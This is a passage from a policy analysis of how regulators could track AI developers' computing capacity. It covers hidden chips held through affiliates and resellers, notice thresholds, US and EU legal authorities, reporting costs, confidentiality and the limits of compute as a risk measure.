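| Provider B, to the reseller | 0 | 9,000, user unknown | 9,000 |
| Total | 26,000 | 43,000 | 17,000 |

The leasing company's notice names the developer as the affiliate's ultimate parent, which reveals that the developer's report omits the affiliate's 8,000 chips. This works only if the leasing company learned who owned the affiliate from someone other than the developer.

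The reseller is harder to find because no notice connects it to the developer. The regulator has to start from B's chips. B has rented out 18,000, but the regulator can identify the users of only 9,000. The other 9,000 went to the reseller, which trains no models, so the regulator asks it who its customer is. Until the reseller answers, the regulator has no particular reason to attribute those chips to this developer.

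B might notice the connection itself, for example if the developer's engineers used both accounts from the same network. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for detecting when one customer acts as several, and think providers probably already do this to stop customers from getting around their terms of service. They also suggest that officials could search the dark web for undisclosed resale of large amounts of compute. Such a search seems unlikely to find this reseller, which has an ordinary contract with B.

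The comparison doesn't detect the crossing any faster than linked notices do. By 31 October, the regulator can attribute 43,000 chips to the developer (the 26,000 in its report, the affiliate's 8,000 and C's new 9,000). If officials then ask the reseller about its customer and give it 30 days to answer, they learn the true October total of 52,000 by 30 November, 60 days after the crossing. The notice of the November purchase, due on 1 December, would take the total to 55,000 even without the reseller's answer, so asking the reseller would gain the regulator only one day.

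Officials could have questioned the reseller much sooner. B's notice about the reseller was due on 31 August, and a reply within 30 days would have arrived before the developer crossed the threshold. It makes sense to question resellers as soon as a large notice arrives instead of waiting for a quarterly report. Here the report mainly provides evidence that the developer left out an affiliate, which a supplier's notice can't provide alone. Whether the developer broke the rules depends on whether the form asked for affiliates' chips.

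If the form did cover all usable chips and the developer answered truthfully, the developer would name both intermediaries in its report. It would list 8,000 chips leased through the affiliate and 9,000 from the reseller that suppliers had filed under other names. The regulator could then correct its links before the next deal.

### Changing the assumptions

Return to the simplest rule, in which suppliers report single deals above a threshold. The result depends heavily on where the threshold is:

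| Smallest deal reported | Deals reported | Total under the developer's name | Total with all names linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 9,000 | 5 | 39,000 | 48,000 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 47,000 | 64,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 9,000 to 8,000 is enough to reveal the crossing if the names are linked. Lowering it further to 5,000 would reveal nothing more about this developer, because none of its deals are between 5,000 and 8,000, but it would add notices about other customers.

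A less burdensome option is to keep the threshold at 10,000, add up each supplier's deals over twelve months, and link the names. B can then combine the developer's direct rental with the reseller's, so it files in August. C files in October and A in November. The regulator sees 56,000 chips by 1 December, about a month later than with the lower threshold, but it processes three notices instead of seven. It never learns about the affiliate's 8,000 chips.

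The regulator could also lower its threshold. The developer would pass a threshold of 40,000 on 1 August, and a full quarterly report would reveal this by 30 October, 90 days later. The report of owned and directly rented chips would now reveal it too, because its December figure is 47,000, but the regulator would receive that report 182 days after the crossing.

More frequent reports help only if they are complete. Monthly reports of all usable chips, each due 30 days after the end of the month, would reveal the October crossing by 30 November, 60 days after it happened instead of 121. Shortening the deadline to five days would cut that to 35 days. Requiring the developer to file within two weeks of passing 50,000 chips would be faster. But if the developer counted only owned and directly rented chips, it would have 35,000 in October and 47,000 in November, so it would not report a crossing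 under any of these schedules.

The share of chips held through intermediaries determines how large the developer can become before its direct holdings reveal the crossing:

directly held chips = true total × (1 − share held through intermediaries)

In this case the developer holds 17,000 of its 64,000 chips, or about 27%, through intermediaries. If that share stayed the same, the developer could reach about 68,000 chips before its direct holdings passed 50,000. With a share of 10%, it could reach about 55,600, and with 50%, 100,000. A developer with 200,000 chips would have to hold at least three-quarters of them through intermediaries to stay hidden.

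Intermediaries therefore matter most in this case. A complete report reveals the crossing at any of these frequencies, but a report of direct holdings never does. With notices, lowering the threshold raises the number of visible chips from 12,000 to 47,000, and linking the names then raises it to 64,000. Both changes are needed to pass 50,000, because linking the names adds nothing at the original threshold.

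This example doesn't support a general ranking of the methods. The direct total of 47,000 is just below the threshold, and with another 4,000 directly rented chips, the incomplete quarterly report would have been sufficient. The crossing also happens on the first day of a quarter, when the delay under quarterly reporting is longest. If it had happened on the last day, the regulator would have received a complete report 30 days later, as quickly as the linked notice.

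Real developers may also add capacity in much larger amounts. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents in one deal, enough to exceed any of these notice thresholds. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large, well-connected cluster to chips scattered among several data centres, so the scattered build-up described here would be inconvenient for training a single large model. It would be less so for answering customers' queries, which a developer can divide among sites.

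The developer in the example also doesn't react to the rules. If it did, it could get 53,900 chips through eleven deals of 4,900, each with a different supplier, without triggering a notice even at the 5,000 threshold.

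## Legal powers, costs and objections

A notice or report is useful only if a regulator can compel someone to file it. No single US law covers everyone whose records a regulator would need, so the government has relied on three older statutes.

### Three older US laws

The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for keeping the military supplied. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from any person if the information helps to administer the Act. It doesn't require a foreign customer or a shipment abroad, which makes it the best existing power for counting a domestic developer's chips.

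The weak point of Section 705 as a legal basis is the defence purpose. The Commerce Department argued that the defence industry needed advanced AI models, and Wilson Sonsini noted a suggestion that the reports might lead to government funding. That is a reasonable basis for an occasional survey, but a weaker one for permanent supervision of commercial developers. No court has settled the question, because BIS never finished the rule. Section 705 also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

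The proposal on foreign cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest and expressly lets him require records and reports about them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling suggests the Court won't read large powers into the Act's general wording, but the text supports a reporting duty more clearly. IEEPA is still of little use for tracking rentals between an American cloud company and an American developer.

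The 2026 remote-access rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers "items" (goods, software and technology) that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It also lets BIS attach conditions to licences. For example, the January 2026 policy on chip exports to China requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, according to the Federal Register.

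The Constitution probably allows reporting duties of this kind. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law that requires banks to report large cash transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An agency that wants to search a cloud provider's customer records would therefore be safer using a subpoena that the provider can challenge before complying.

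### Whether export law covers computing services

A company that rents a chip remotely sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. In earlier guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Wiley adds that BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, provided foreign users couldn't download it.

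The 2026 rule avoids this by attaching the licence requirement to the chip. A seller needs a licence because of what the buyer will do with the hardware, which is how American end-use controls have long worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS also has some basis for covering later changes of use, because the 2018 Act's definition of a transfer within a foreign country includes a change of end use.

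That argument is fairly good for new chips. It is weaker when a Malaysian operator that has had its chips for two years signs up one more customer, because no chips are sold or shipped and only the service is new.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, and points out that the agency had lobbied for a bill that would grant that authority. The bill would let BIS license remote access and penalise violations, as it already does for exports (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed its version when the rule came out. BIS could reply that Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has, but a company challenging the rule would surely cite the agency's support for the bill.

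*Loper Bright* (2024) would also help a challenger, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Congress may settle the matter first. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date given in Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act in the annual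 defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports might produce good leads, but nobody could calculate a developer's total compute from them.

### Who is out of reach

US export law covers many foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 rule keeps this worldwide reach for advanced chips. It also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small the chips' share of the value. BIS enforces such claims. In June 2026 it fined Bosch about $36 million over Huawei-bound sensors and software made by two German subsidiaries (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*,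 2026).

BIS has less power over a foreign data centre than these claims suggest. Its inspectors need the host government's cooperation, so its main threat is to stop future shipments. Under the 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. These threats work on an operator that wants more American chips, but less well on one that already has enough or can buy from Huawei.

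The table shows which US law a regulator could use to get information in each of five cases, assuming the defence purpose meets the requirements of the Defense Production Act.

| Case | Defense Production Act | IEEPA | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer owns H100s in Texas | Yes | No | No |
| A US provider rents H100s in Texas to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes | No |
| A US developer rents H100s from a Malaysian operator | Yes, from the developer | Possibly | Chip shipments only |
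| A Malaysian operator rents H100s to a Chinese company | No | No | Yes, above the threshold, though the authority is disputed |
| A Chinese developer uses Huawei chips in China | No | No | Not in practice |

BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break US rules. But a Chinese developer is unlikely to tell the US government how many it has.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its chips are. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the model's technical documentation, which includes training compute, training time and energy use. The Commission can also ask for whatever else it needs to check compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or giving misleading answers. For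 a company with a turnover of €30 billion, a fine of up to €900 million is a much better deterrent than the Defense Production Act's $10,000.

Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate training compute from the hardware they used and how long it ran. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could have passed 10^25. The Commission could reasonably ask such a developer which chips it used and when.

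The EU would find it harder to justify asking for a developer's entire stock of chips, including those that only answer customers' queries, because it has to connect each request to compliance with the AI Act. Article 91 also applies to the model's provider, not the cloud company that rents out the chips. The EU can therefore check a claim about one model, but it has no routine way to keep a running total of a developer's compute or compare the developer's figures with its suppliers'.

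### What reporting costs

The cost to developers is small. BIS's estimate for the 2024 proposal works out to about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or $66,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the cost would be trivial even if BIS's estimate were ten times too low.

Suppliers have a stronger objection, because they have to find out about their customers' customers. They take a risk if they don't ask, since "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

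More data centres also need careful checks now. BIS guidance in May 2025 drew exporters' attention to sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 6,700 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. The 758 H100s that exceed the new threshold need only about 1.1 megawatts. A fairly small data centre serving restricted companies could therefore provide enough computing power to trigger the licence requirement.

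Holland & Knight calls the result "a significant new compliance burden" across the chip and AI supply chain. The penalties encourage companies to be cautious. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. On that basis, an unlicensed $100 million server sale could cost the seller $200 million. A large cloud company can hire more lawyers, but a small reseller may turn away customers whose ownership is hard to establish, including innocent ones. An estimate of filing hours would not include these refusals.

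The government also needs staff. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS received $44 million more for enforcement and technology protection in the 2026 fiscal year and requested another $215 million for 2027. The requested increase would more than double its enforcement team, though that team covers all export controls, not only those on AI chips.

Besides paperwork, companies have objected to losing market share and to relying on unproven technology. In January 2025 Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. An industry group that included Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government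 audits. This makes the feasibility objection much less convincing, although the software still has to work on chips whose owners want to hide them.

Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

### Keeping the figures secret

Because a cloud bill lists only chips and hours, a regulator can collect bills from providers without learning what any customer is working on.

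A central record of everyone's bills and contracts would reveal much more. If a developer doubles the capacity it has on order for next March, it is probably preparing a large training run or expecting many more users. A competitor could time its own product release accordingly. A cloud provider that learned the developer had no other supplier could raise its price. Foreign intelligence services would want the same information, and the addresses of the data centres would help anyone planning sabotage.

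Government systems are not a particularly safe place to keep the sensitive data that developers report. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. A year later, her department proposed that AI developers send it their notifications by email. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did ask for comments on how to collect and store sensitive data.

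The Defense Production Act restricts publication of information that a company has asked the government to keep confidential, and officials who wilfully disclose it can go to prison. Neither provision prevents hacking, so it makes sense to limit the information that hackers could steal.

Reports could give compute in bands, such as 50,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents. But a band that wide could easily hide a shortfall of 3,500 chips, which would make reconciliation nearly useless.

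A better option is for the developer to keep the detailed list and send the regulator its total with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list. Changing even one serial number would make the code no longer match, so an inspector can ask for the list months later and confirm that it is the original. The developer would have to mix random data into the list before calculating the code, so that a thief couldn't test guesses against it. However, the regulator can't compare individual entries until it asks for them. Plans and orders are more sensitive than current holdings, so the regulator could also keep them in a separate system that few officials can open.

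### Whether capacity is a good measure of risk

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for two years, a result that once took 32,500 H100s would take about 4,100.

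The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best-known example. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model, V3, in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s for AI work. The reported training comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

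DeepSeek had more chips than those 2,048. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, as well as many slower chips. If that is right, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents for position reports would have covered the company even though its training run fell below every legal limit. The case suggests that counting accumulated capacity can catch developers that training thresholds miss. The estimate is unconfirmed, however, and no American reporting rule could have made DeepSeek file.

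A second objection is that developers can spread training over several sites. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. It trained the larger INTELLECT-3, released that November, on a single cluster of 512 H200s, which suggests that one site was still more convenient. Spreading out the work can keep each cluster below a threshold for single clusters, but it doesn't change the developer's total compute.

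The third objection is that many chips serve users and don't train anything. This objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for users. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 also shows most of its compute going to research and development. The objection applies more to Google and Meta, which use large numbers of AI chips for search, advertising and other products, though they could move some of those chips to training.

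A developer's computing capacity is a poor guide to how good its models are. Meta's AI lab had about five-sixths of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, yet the Llama 4 models it released that year were weaker than Anthropic's. Ranking developers by number of chips would not have shown that difference.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler support using compute only as a first filter. Regulators can measure it before a model exists and use it to decide whom to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler write about training compute, but their argument applies at least as well to capacity, which is visible earlier. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports that limited use. A developer that assembles 50,000 H100-equivalents has spent well over a billion dollars or committed to large rental bills, and asking what they are for would add little burden.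 Restricting the developer on that basis alone would be much harder to justify. A regulator also shouldn't treat a small total as proof of safety, because small developers can start from powerful models that others have published.

### Regulating companies by size or research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than using each model's training compute as the main trigger. A company's total spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply.

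They argue that many of the risks depend on how the company behaves. It may secure its models badly, or use a dangerous one internally before releasing it. They also argue that a rule about individual models can become outdated when developers change how they train, while a spending threshold would still cover the same few companies and exempt small start-ups.

Research spending is a better trigger than revenue for this purpose. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A revenue threshold like the $500 million one in California's and New York's laws would miss such a company, however many chips it bought.

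Whether a developer meets a spending threshold depends partly on how its costs are counted. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year and two developers each use 100,000 H100s entirely for research, with no other research costs. The first bought its chips for $30,000 each and spreads the $3 billion over five years. With $100 million a year for electricity, its annual cost is $700 million. The second rents its chips at $2 an hour each and pays about $1.75 billion a year. Only the second would be covered, although both have the same capacity. If the rule instead counted the full purchase price in the year of purchase, the first developer would be covered that year but could fall below the threshold the next.

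A regulator could correct for this by assigning owned chips a standard rental value, but it would then need to know how many chips the company has. It would also need that count for tasks it can't do with a spending figure, such as testing a claim about the size of a training run or applying an export limit of 12 million TPP.

The company-based approach reduces the amount of counting needed. A regulator could use audited accounts to identify perhaps a dozen large developers and require full position reports only from them. It would still want suppliers' notices to check those reports and to find any company that had put its chips, and the spending on them, in an affiliate outside its accounts.
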